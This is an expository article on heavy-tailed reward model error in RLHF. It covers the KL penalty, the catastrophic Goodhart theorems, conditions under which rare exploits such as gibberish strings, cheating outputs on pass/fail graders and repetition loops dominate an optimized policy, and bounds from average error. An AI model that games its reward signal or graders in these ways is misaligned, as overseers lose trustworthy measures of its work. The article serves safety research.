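# Rare and adversarial inputs as a source of heavy-tailed reward model error

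## Reward models, their errors, and what a heavy tail is

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response. AI developers use it to train another model, usually a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks, to produce responses that score highly. The score substitutes for a more expensive measure, most often the judgment of a person who has read the response, and it is sometimes wrong. The errors tend to be small on ordinary responses but can be very large on rare ones, such as a phrase repeated hundreds of times or a string of gibberish found by searching for high scores. Statisticians call a quantity heavy-tailed when its extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Theoretical work from 2023 and 2024 linked the safety of training on a reward model to whether its error is heavy-tailed. Whether a few strange inputs can make the error heavy-tailed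 depends on which population of inputs is considered, and there is more than one reasonable choice.

### How a reward model becomes a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, developed a method for language models that developers still broadly follow. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write four continuations of each text and asked human labelers to pick the best. They asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. They fitted a scoring model to these choices. If the four continuations have scores r₁ to r₄, the model predicts that a labeler will pick number i with probability e^(rᵢ) divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual picks more probable.

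With two responses, A and B, the same formula is the Bradley–Terry model, the most common choice today:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73 percent chance, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method needs no absolute reward labels, only correctly ordered pairs. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues set it by shifting and rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's own outputs. On that scale, a score of 5 is five standard deviations above the starting model's average.

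In the next stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is called the policy in reinforcement learning, and the version from before this stage is the base policy.

Reward model errors can come from labelers, who may, for instance, reward a wrong answer for its confident tone. They can also arise when the model generalizes from labeled responses to unlabeled ones. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on about 5,000 human comparisons and then used it to score two million responses. If the policy changes a lot during training, many of those responses will be unlike anything a labeler saw. To address this, they collected fresh labels on the policy's current outputs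 during training. On one summarization task, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71 percent of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on base policy outputs, but on the style tasks the fresh labels made no real difference.

The proxy reward U is the score the reward model gives a response, the true utility V is the response's actual value on the same scale, and X is the error, so that U = V + X. A response that scores 3 but has a true utility of 1 has an error of 2. Nobody observes V or X directly, and the split between them is partly a convention, but it lets us ask whether training that raises U is raising V or only X.

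### Why the policy pays for drifting

When training a policy to maximize U, most developers also penalize it for moving away from the base policy. The penalty depends on how improbable the policy's outputs were under the base policy.

The surprisal of an output is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the base policy, measured in nats. An output that the base policy produces once in a thousand tries has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A passage of 24 tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming next, therefore has a surprisal of 55 nats.

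KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures drift for the policy as a whole. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy, then average over the outputs the trained policy produces:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ the base policy. Suppose training raises that one-in-a-thousand output to half of the policy's outputs, while all others shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.8 nats. KL-penalized training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence, where β is the KL coefficient, measured in reward per nat. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change would be 0.28 points of reward.

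The penalty is asymmetric because it is averaged over the trained policy's outputs. A policy can drop most of the base policy's usual outputs with a fairly small penalty, but the penalty is large if it takes up outputs that the base policy hardly ever produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, adds the limiting case, in which the base policy gives an output probability zero and the penalty is infinite if the trained policy gives it any probability at all. Language models give nearly every string some probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite.

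Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were still valid, and partly because their labelers judged only style, so they relied on the base policy to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and floods of special characters as results of optimization going wrong. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

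### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how likely a random variable X is to exceed a value t as t grows. The distribution is light-tailed if this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−λt) with λ > 0, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential, however small λ is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the heavy-tailed condition as e^(λt) × P(X > t) going to infinity as t grows, for every λ > 0.

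The table compares a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (for t of at least 1).

| Distribution | Exceeds 5 | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 20 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | Light |
| Exponential | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | Light |
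| Power law | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Heavy |

The exponential and the power law predict almost the same number of values above 5 units, about seven or eight in a thousand samples. Above 20 units their probabilities differ by a factor of about 60,000, but it takes many thousands of samples to see the difference. This makes it hard to determine the tail of a reward model's error from a modest sample.

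The exponential distribution is the natural border between light and heavy tails because KL divergence is calculated from logarithms of probability. Raising the threshold that an error must exceed from 10 to 20 adds about 151 nats of surprisal under the normal distribution, 10 under the exponential and 2.1 under the power law. Doubling the threshold again, to 40, adds 20 nats under the exponential and the same 2.1 under the power law. With a heavy tail, each extra unit of error therefore adds less surprisal as the error grows.

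Heavy tails need not be power laws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of distributions whose tails shrink roughly like e^(−t^θ). At θ = 2 the tail resembles that of a normal distribution, at θ = 1 that of an exponential, and below 1 it is heavy. The paper uses "sub-Gaussian" and "sub-exponential" for tails no heavier than those of the named distribution, so a sub-exponential variable is light-tailed. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "subexponential", without the hyphen, for a standard class of heavy-tailed distributions.

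Strictly speaking, a language model's reward cannot have a heavy tail, because a model with a limited context and a fixed vocabulary can produce only finitely many strings. The number is very large (GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ passages of 24 tokens), but one of those strings must have the highest score. The probability of exceeding that score is zero, whereas a heavy tail must decay more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and instead call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

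The substitute is sensible, but it changes what one can claim. "Sufficiently large" sets no threshold. Instead of relying on a theorem about limits, one has to ask how high the worst scores go and how improbable the outputs that earn them are under the base policy. The substitute also leaves little room for heavy tails when a judge or a test suite can only return 0 or 1, although such a grader can still pass work it should have failed.

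### Where the question came from

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest measurements also selects for noise that happened to raise them. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

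Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied regressional Goodhart in a May 2023 blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* They modeled optimization as drawing outcomes at random and keeping only those whose proxy U = V + X exceeds a rising threshold. Here V is the true utility and X is the error, which they assumed is independent of V. They asked how much V the remaining outcomes have as the threshold rises.

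If the true value V and the error are both normal with equal spread, each makes up half of the proxy score U on average. A selected output with U = 6 has an average V of about 3, and one with U = 12 has an average V of about 6. Harder selection therefore always raises V on average, even though half of the increase in U is error. Very large values are disproportionately rare under a normal distribution, so a high total is most likely to come from a moderate amount of each part.

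When the tails are heavy, the most likely way to reach a high total is with one enormous term and one ordinary term. Under Thomas and Kwa's assumptions, if the error X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the enormous term is almost always X. As the threshold rises, the average V of the samples above it then falls toward the average of the whole population. They called this catastrophic Goodhart, because in the limit selection achieves nothing. Under the same assumptions, if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected samples instead grows without bound.

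Thomas and Kwa applied it to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. If people have AI write alignment proposals and keep the ones that human raters score highest, the raters' errors should be light-tailed for the process to be safe. To the extent that the model holds, they wrote, a large part of alignment reduces to finding a classifier that has light-tailed errors, can evaluate complicated plans, and is not dangerous itself.

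They also named two weak points in the argument. Training is not the same as selection, and error is unlikely to be independent of utility, because ambitious plans are both more consequential and harder to judge. The argument depends on independence more than it may seem to. Kwa and colleagues later gave a counterexample in which V is normal and the error is also normal, but occurs only on outputs whose V lies within one unit of average. This error is light-tailed and unbiased. Hard selection still picks mostly these middling outputs, because error can raise only their scores, and V never gets beyond one unit above average however high the threshold. Repetition loops and gibberish are closer to this case than to independent noise, because the strangeness of the text causes both the reward model's error and the low value. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, they belong to extremal Goodhart,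 which the 2023 argument did not set out to model.

The 2024 paper moved from selection to KL-penalized training, and its negative result no longer assumes that error and true utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the base policy while true utility is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with true utility no better than the base policy's. If error and utility are instead independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without bound as the KL coefficient approaches zero.

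The reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked mostly light-tailed, but a companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, argued that future rewards might be heavy-tailed. Several of its examples are exploits. Agents in simulated physics have found bugs that yield values thousands of times larger than normal, and a policy might manipulate a judge with an open-ended scale into giving an enormous score.

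### A tail belongs to a distribution

A reward model is a function from strings to numbers, so its outputs have a tail only once we specify how the strings are sampled.

A scorer might overrate a response by one point for every copy of some stock phrase. Under one policy, each further copy has a 5% chance, so the probability of at least k copies falls exponentially and the error is light-tailed. Under another policy, the probability of at least k copies is 1/k³, so the error follows the power law in the table. Here a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it has run: the chance of one more copy is 12.5% after the first, 75% after the tenth and 97% after the hundredth. The scorer and the possible strings are the same in both cases, so the tails differ only because the policies give those strings different probabilities.

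Zhang and colleagues observe that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for most of their experiments. But they also describe attacks that search directly over tokens and find rare, often nonsensical sequences that receive disproportionately large rewards.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model in which the gap is easy to calculate. There is one good output, worth 0, and a group of bad ones, each worth −1, which an AI judge mistakenly scores above the good one. Suppose the base policy produces a bad output once in a thousand tries and the judge gives it +1. A hundred samples from the base policy will contain no bad output nine times out of ten, and the judge's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is 0.004. Yet the policy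 that is optimal for the judge's score under a KL coefficient of 0.1 produces bad outputs about 96 percent of the time. No error in this example exceeds 2, so the tail is not heavy in any sense. Bad outputs dominate because the judge over-scores them by enough, at that coefficient, to outweigh their surprisal of only 7 nats under the base policy.

Whether rare inputs matter depends on the distribution they are drawn from, and there are three candidates. One is a uniform draw from the set of all possible strings. This set contains every exploit, but a string drawn this way is almost certainly gibberish that no useful policy would write, so a badly wrong score on it may never affect anything.

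Reward model error can also be measured over the distribution of base policy outputs. The 2024 theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* uses this distribution, specifying an error that is heavy-tailed "under π0", the base policy. Anyone with the model can sample from it before training starts, but the outputs with extreme errors may be too rare to appear in any sample a developer could practically collect.

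The last candidate is the distribution of outputs that the trained policy produces, which are the responses that actually receive the reward. But this distribution does not exist until the policy has been trained, and it depends on the algorithm, the KL coefficient and the length of the run. An exploit that is out of reach in a short run with a strong KL penalty may be common in a longer run without one.

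## Theory: when a rare input is worth its cost to the optimizer

An over-scored output raises a policy's average reward in proportion to how often the policy produces it, but it also increases the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The theorem on heavy tails compares these two effects as outputs become rarer and their scores higher. Kwa and colleagues prove it first for distributions of scores (their Theorem 1) and then for language models (Theorem 3). Both proofs are short and show exactly where the argument depends on the base policy.

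### A high average at almost no divergence

Let Q be the distribution of scores that the base policy's outputs receive. By Theorem 1, if Q is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target score, however high, and any positive bound on KL divergence, however small, there is a distribution P whose mean is above the target and whose KL divergence from Q is below the bound.

The proof builds P by moving probability into the tail of Q. It fixes a constant c, which sets the size of the gain, and a threshold t larger than c. It then scales up the part of Q above t until its total probability is c/t and scales down the rest to total 1 − c/t, keeping the proportions within each part the same.

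Nearly c/t of the probability has moved from ordinary scores to scores above t, so the mean rises by at least roughly (c/t) × t = c. If Q has mean zero, the exact lower bound is c − t × S(t), and the correction t × S(t) goes to zero as t grows because Q's mean is finite.

For the cost, P is Q multiplied by one constant above t and by another below it, so the divergence has only two terms:

KL(P‖Q) = (c/t) ln((c/t)/S(t)) + (1 − c/t) ln((1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t)))

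The second term goes to zero because both 1 − c/t and 1 − S(t) approach 1. The first term is smaller than (c/t) × ln(1/S(t)), the frequency of the high scores times their surprisal. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/S(t)) eventually drops below a × t for any positive a, so the first term drops below (c/t) × a × t = ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the first term goes to zero too, while the mean stays up by c, whatever value of c we chose.

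The table gives the cost of this construction, in nats, for c = 10 and the three distributions from the earlier table.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

The mean rises by 10 in the exponential and normal columns, and by about 15 in the power-law column, where scores above t average 1.5t. Under the power law, the same gain takes less divergence as t increases. Kwa and colleagues also plot a variant for a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which the share above t is 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. In this variant, as t increases, the mean grows without limit while the divergence still shrinks to zero.

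Moving probability to a far threshold is a wasteful way to raise the mean of a light-tailed distribution. The cheapest way to add 10 to the mean costs 7.6 nats for the exponential and 50 for the normal. But no method makes the cost vanish, which is Theorem 2 of the same paper: if Q is light-tailed, a limited divergence allows only a limited mean, and the mean returns to Q's as the divergence goes to zero. An inequality that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains in a few lines explains why. For any λ > 0,

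λ × (mean of P) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^(λU)]

where E_Q is the average over Q. For a light upper tail the last term is finite at some λ, which caps the mean. For a heavy one it is infinite at every λ, and the inequality puts no limit on anything.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same effect with a finite number of scores. The n scores are independent, and each exceeds x with probability e^(−√x), which gives a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 2. A selector picks the highest score with probability 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. With a million scores, the highest averages about 209 and the selector picks it 7% of the time, which raises the average selected score by about 15. With 10¹² scores, the increase is about 29. The mutual information between scores and choice, a KL divergence that measures how much the choice depends on the scores, rises only from 0.74 to 0.84 nats.

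### From scores to policies

Theorem 1 does not apply directly to policies, because a language model chooses tokens and two different texts can have the same score. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies, using the facts that appending a token to a text has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

Every string that scores above t gets the same boost, (c/t)/S(t), and every other string gets the same small reduction. The KL divergence between the two distributions over strings equals the divergence between the distributions of scores, plus a term for any change in how the probability of each score is divided among strings. That term is zero because strings with the same score have their probabilities changed by the same factor. The corresponding policy picks each token with the probability that the new distribution gives it, conditional on the text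 so far. The paper measures divergence as an average per token, which cannot exceed the total, so the bound also holds for the policy.

The proof depends on the tail only through S(t), the total base-policy probability of all strings that score above t, so the number of such strings does not matter. A reward model can greatly overrate a billion strings and still have a light tail if the base policy generates them rarely enough relative to their scores. It can also have a heavy tail from overrating a single pattern of phrasing, if the base policy readily extends that pattern.

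The proof would work equally well if the heavy tail came from real value instead of error. But if utility is assumed to be light-tailed, then by Theorem 2, V stays near the base policy's level whenever the divergence is small, so a very large U must come from error.

Policies of this kind are also hard to detect by reading a handful of responses. In the last row of the table, 999 in 1,000 outputs come from the ordinary part of the base policy's distribution. A plot of the rewards, however, would immediately show scores above 10,000.

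The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case V might grow too. They expect a worse result when the objective counts only a bounded function of the average reward. Once that function is near its maximum, the optimizer can improve the objective only by reducing divergence, so the policy moves back toward the base policy and V returns toward its original value.

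They are also pessimistic about capping the divergence, or adjusting β to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They imagine a policy with three settings: the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits require more divergence, so under a cap the policy must offset them by exploiting less often or lowering quality. When exploits already supply most of the reward, lowering quality loses less reward, so they think the policy will probably do that, though they have not proved it.

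### When one exploit takes over

With a finite set of outputs, the limits in these theorems are out of reach, but there is an exact formula for what a KL penalty allows. The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman states the condition for this optimum: Z, which is the base policy's average of e^(U/β), must be finite. This is automatic if there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper limit. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

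GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare two outputs, a and b:

ln(π*(a)/π*(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (U(a) − U(b))/β

The equation comes from work on why training makes a model's outputs less varied, but it also holds when a score is wrong. In one simulation from that work, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the base policy, while another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The extra 0.25 of reward should outweigh the extra 1.9 nats of surprisal once β is below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the higher-reward group did become the more probable one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

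Now take an exploit with surprisal L, so that its base probability is e^(−L), and suppose that it scores M points more than everything else. Its odds against all other outputs under the optimal policy are approximately

e^(−L) × e^(M/β) = e^((M − βL)/β)

The exploit therefore takes over when its reward premium M exceeds βL, the penalty in points of reward for its surprisal L. In the toy model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the bad outputs had a premium of 1 and a surprisal of 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty was only 0.69, which is less than the premium.

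The changeover is abrupt when β is small. At β = 0.1, an exploit with a surprisal of 50 nats incurs a penalty of 5 points. Raising its premium from 4.5 to 5.5 increases its share of the optimal policy's outputs from 0.7% to 99.3%. A modest change in the reward model or in β can thus turn an exploit that almost never appears into one that almost always does.

The condition is rough because ordinary outputs vary in score, and the optimizer can also gain reward by favoring the better ones. If their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.5, the best policy without the exploit scores 2 points above the base average at a KL divergence of 2 nats, for a net gain of 1 after the KL penalty. An exploit with a surprisal of 20 nats incurs a penalty of 10 points, so it must score about 11 points above the base average to dominate the optimized policy. Exploits are therefore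 less competitive when the optimizer can find many legitimate improvements at low KL divergence.

When several exploits exist, the optimizer favors the one with the largest M − βL, and which one that is can depend on β. Suppose a common exploit has a premium of 3 and a surprisal of 10 nats, and a rare one has a premium of 20 and a surprisal of 300 nats. At β = 0.1, the net gain is 2 for the common exploit and −10 for the rare one. At β = 0.01, it is 2.9 for the common exploit and 17 for the rare one. Lowering the KL coefficient increases the net gain from exploits, and the increase is largest for the rarest ones.

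Let L(t) = −ln S(t) be the surprisal of scoring above t by any route. The tail is heavy exactly when surprisal grows more slowly than reward, so that L(t)/t falls to zero as t grows. Then, for every β, the reward t eventually exceeds the penalty βL(t), and the difference keeps growing. With a light tail, L(t) eventually grows at least in proportion to t, so a large enough β makes the penalty exceed the reward for all extreme scores. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, any β above 1 is large enough. For a normal distribution, L(t) grows like t²/2, so any positive β is enough.

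A score with an upper limit, unlike an unbounded one, restricts how rare an exploit can be and still displace failures. A pass/fail grader gives an exploit at most 1 point more than a failure, so an exploit with a surprisal above 1/β nats cannot displace failures. At β = 0.1, this excludes exploits rarer than about 1 in 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the limit is 1,000 nats, which excludes very little.

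An exploit of such a grader gets the same reward as an honest pass, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that outputs with equal rewards keep their base-policy ratio at every β. If the base policy solves a task honestly 30% of the time and cheats once in 10,000 tries, the optimal policy has 3,000 honest passes for each exploit. If the base policy solves a task honestly once in a million tries and cheats once in a thousand, the optimal policy cheats a thousand times as often as it solves the task honestly. The danger of a rare exploit under a bounded score therefore depends on how rare honest passes are.

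Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that imposing a bound can misstate the goal. Stock trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading agent's reward removes its incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### One string or a whole class

The surprisal in the takeover condition can be that of a single string or that of a class of strings, which can be much lower. The 24-token text from the first section has a surprisal of 55 nats. If 10²⁰ equally improbable texts all trigger the same error, their combined probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the surprisal of the class is 9.2 nats. A policy that samples from the class in the base policy's proportions therefore has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base policy, compared with 55 nats for a policy that always produces the same member.

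Suppose a policy uses an exploit for 1% of its outputs and otherwise matches the base policy. For a class with base probability 1 in 10,000, the divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.04 nats

Kwa and colleagues searched over tokens and found a real example of the single string, with a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2 7B-chat. Using it 1% of the time adds about 13.35 nats of KL divergence, nearly 400 times as much.

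At β = 0.1 and this rate of use, the class raises the optimizer's objective if it scores more than 0.36 points above average. The string would have to score about 133 points above average. It actually scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own outputs, so using it 1% of the time adds about 0.019 to the average reward (the paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match the two scores it gives).

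Even when β is low enough to meet the takeover condition, the optimizer would not favor this string, because ordinary text can reach the same score with much less divergence from the base policy. The condition holds at any β below 1.90/1,339.7, or about 0.0014, and some developers train with coefficients that low. Kwa and colleagues make this comparison by conditioning, which means keeping only the base policy's highest-scoring outputs. A policy that always gave outputs from the base policy's best one in 630,000 would diverge from it by 13.35 nats. At a β of 0.0014, the penalty for that is about 0.019, and the policy would gain far more reward than that. The reward model does misjudge the string, which is very improbable under the base policy, but the string's score is too ordinary for the error to matter.

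### Repetition loops

A repetition loop could plausibly produce a heavy tail, because each copy of a phrase can add to the score while making the next copy more likely. Whether the tail is heavy depends on how fast the base policy's probability of producing another copy increases with each repetition.

Suppose first that it does not increase. The reward model adds r points for each repeat, and the base policy continues the loop with a fixed probability p. A loop of at least k repeats then has probability p^k and earns at least kr. Its surprisal is k × (−ln p), so reward and surprisal grow in proportion and the tail is exponential. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z contains the sum of (p × e^(r/β))^k over all k, which is finite only if p × e^(r/β) is below 1. An optimum therefore exists only for

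β > r/(−ln p)

Each further repeat earns a reward of r and incurs a penalty of β × (−ln p). If the reward is larger than the penalty, the policy should never stop. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the threshold is β = 0.095. The loop runs for 9 repeats on average under the base policy. Under the optimal policy, it runs for about 18 at β = 0.2 and 186 at β = 0.1. Below β = 0.095, it runs until it reaches the developer's length limit.

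Entering the loop also adds to the KL penalty, but only once, so the threshold stays the same. The size of this addition can be roughly estimated from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. When the model always chose the most probable next token, 73.66% of passages ended in repetition, compared with 0.22% when it sampled from its full distribution and 0.28% in human text. The base policy in the KL formula is the model that samples, so the 0.22% rate applies, and entering a loop adds about 6.1 nats. With p and r as before and β = 0.05, the net gain from repeating offsets the entry penalty after about 65 repeats.

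A loop can also strengthen itself as it repeats, like the power-law loop in the first section. If the chance of stopping at repeat k is c/k, the probability of reaching k repeats falls roughly as 1/k^c (c is close to 3 for the earlier loop). Surprisal then grows only as c × ln k, while reward still grows as rk. For any β, the reward from a long enough loop therefore exceeds β times its surprisal.

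| β | Repeats needed for the loop to repay its price (c = 3, r = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | about 31,000 |

With a power law, no β is high enough unless response length is limited, as it always is in practice. If the limit allows 800 repeats, a β above roughly 0.4 is enough to make even the longest loop not worthwhile to the optimizer. If it allows 8,000, β must be above about 3. The required β grows almost in proportion to the length limit, whereas with a fixed p it hardly depends on the limit. A developer who allows longer responses without raising β may therefore make a loop worthwhile that wasn't before.

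Language models grow more confident as they repeat themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this more systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and random strings of tokens, repeated every sentence 100 times, and ran the text through a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The average token probability then rose almost monotonically before leveling off. It rose more slowly for random strings.

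Later work found the effect in larger and quite different models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the study of repeated sentences, reports a significant increase after ten repeats in every model tested, including OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes the effect in systems that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds.

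Xu and colleagues saw the chance of continuing level off. If it stays at a ceiling below 1, the tail is eventually exponential, and some β is enough. But that β may have to be large. With r = 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.99 per repeat, the threshold is about 1.0, ten times as high as for p = 0.9. And 100 repeats are too few to establish that there is a ceiling below 1, because a power law with c = 3 has a 97% chance of continuing at the hundredth repeat and would look much like a curve that had leveled off at 97%.

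An experiment on reasoning models suggests how the tail could be heavier than either of these. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observed that a model's predictions look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become increasingly confident as it continues. To reproduce this, they trained small models to find paths through a graph, and in 0.1% of the training examples the path went back and forth endlessly between two points. The probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued in these models, but stayed roughly constant in models trained without those examples.

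This is probably because the longer a text has looped, the more likely it is to belong to the small group that always loops. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would produce an endless loop once in a thousand tries, so the surprisal of a loop would never exceed 6.9 nats, whatever its length. Only the length limit would bound the reward available for that surprisal. Pipis and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining data could have the same effect, since it contains a few texts that repeat something many times.

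How often real models enter such loops depends heavily on how they sample. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics problems, one 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and another in 30% when they always chose the most probable token. Looping largely disappeared at higher sampling temperatures, which make improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier findings that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain what comes next, and that smaller models do so more. So the surprisal of a loop also varies with the model and the prompt, and a hard question may make it much lower.

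These studies cover the surprisal of loops, but none of them measured rewards. A loop with low surprisal does no harm if the reward model gives it a low score.

### Whether every possible string should count

Nobody can list in advance the outputs that a training run will reach. One response is to consider every possible string, on the grounds that a strong enough optimizer may find any of them. By that standard, a reward model with even a few absurd scores would be unsafe to optimize. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own search. They could not check all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so they could not rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

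The argument has some force, because as β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring strings, however improbable they were.

But giving each string equal weight ignores the KL penalty for producing it. A short stock refusal is one of so many possible strings that it has no effect on the tail when all count equally. Yet if the base policy gives that refusal once in a thousand responses, the optimizer can exploit a large error on it with little penalty. Gibberish makes up almost all possible strings, but its penalty is extremely large. The input with log-probability −1,339.7 was 133 tokens long, which is about 10 nats per token, as if each token had been picked at random from 24,000. At β = 0.1, gibberish like this needs about one extra point of reward per token to offset the penalty.

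The reply gets weaker as β falls, since at β = 0.001 a hundred tokens of gibberish incur a penalty of only about one point. Counting all strings equally is still the wrong measure, because with no penalty a perfect optimizer picks the highest-scoring string, however many others come close. The shape of the tail over all strings would matter to an optimizer that guessed strings at random, which is not how language models are trained.

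The all-strings view is most convincing for a program that searches directly over tokens, because such a search need not start from the base policy and incurs no penalty for leaving it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is limited by the base policy even when β is zero, because a policy must produce an output before the reward can reinforce it. An output with a surprisal of 7 nats turns up about once in a thousand samples. One with a surprisal of 1,340 nats will practically never turn up unless training reaches it through smaller steps that each earn some reward. A loop offers such steps if every repeat earns a little reward, but an isolated string of gibberish may not.

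## Theory: from small average error to bounds on an optimized policy

The takeover condition in the previous section compares an exploit's premium with its surprisal, and a developer who has not found the exploit knows neither number. The developer usually knows only the reward model's average error, or its average accuracy at predicting labelers' choices, on responses like those in its training data.

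Suppose a reward model scores every output correctly except for one class of exploits. The base policy produces one of these exploits once in 10,000 outputs on average, and the reward model scores each one 1,000 points too high. Under the base policy, the error has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10. But a developer who checks 10,000 base policy outputs has a 37% chance of finding no exploits and therefore measuring zero error.

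### Low error on the training data

*From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in a reward model's accuracy between its training distribution and the optimized policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that were accurate on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality falls.

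In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare a reward model's expected error on a data distribution with regret, the true utility lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one, for reinforcement learning in general. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

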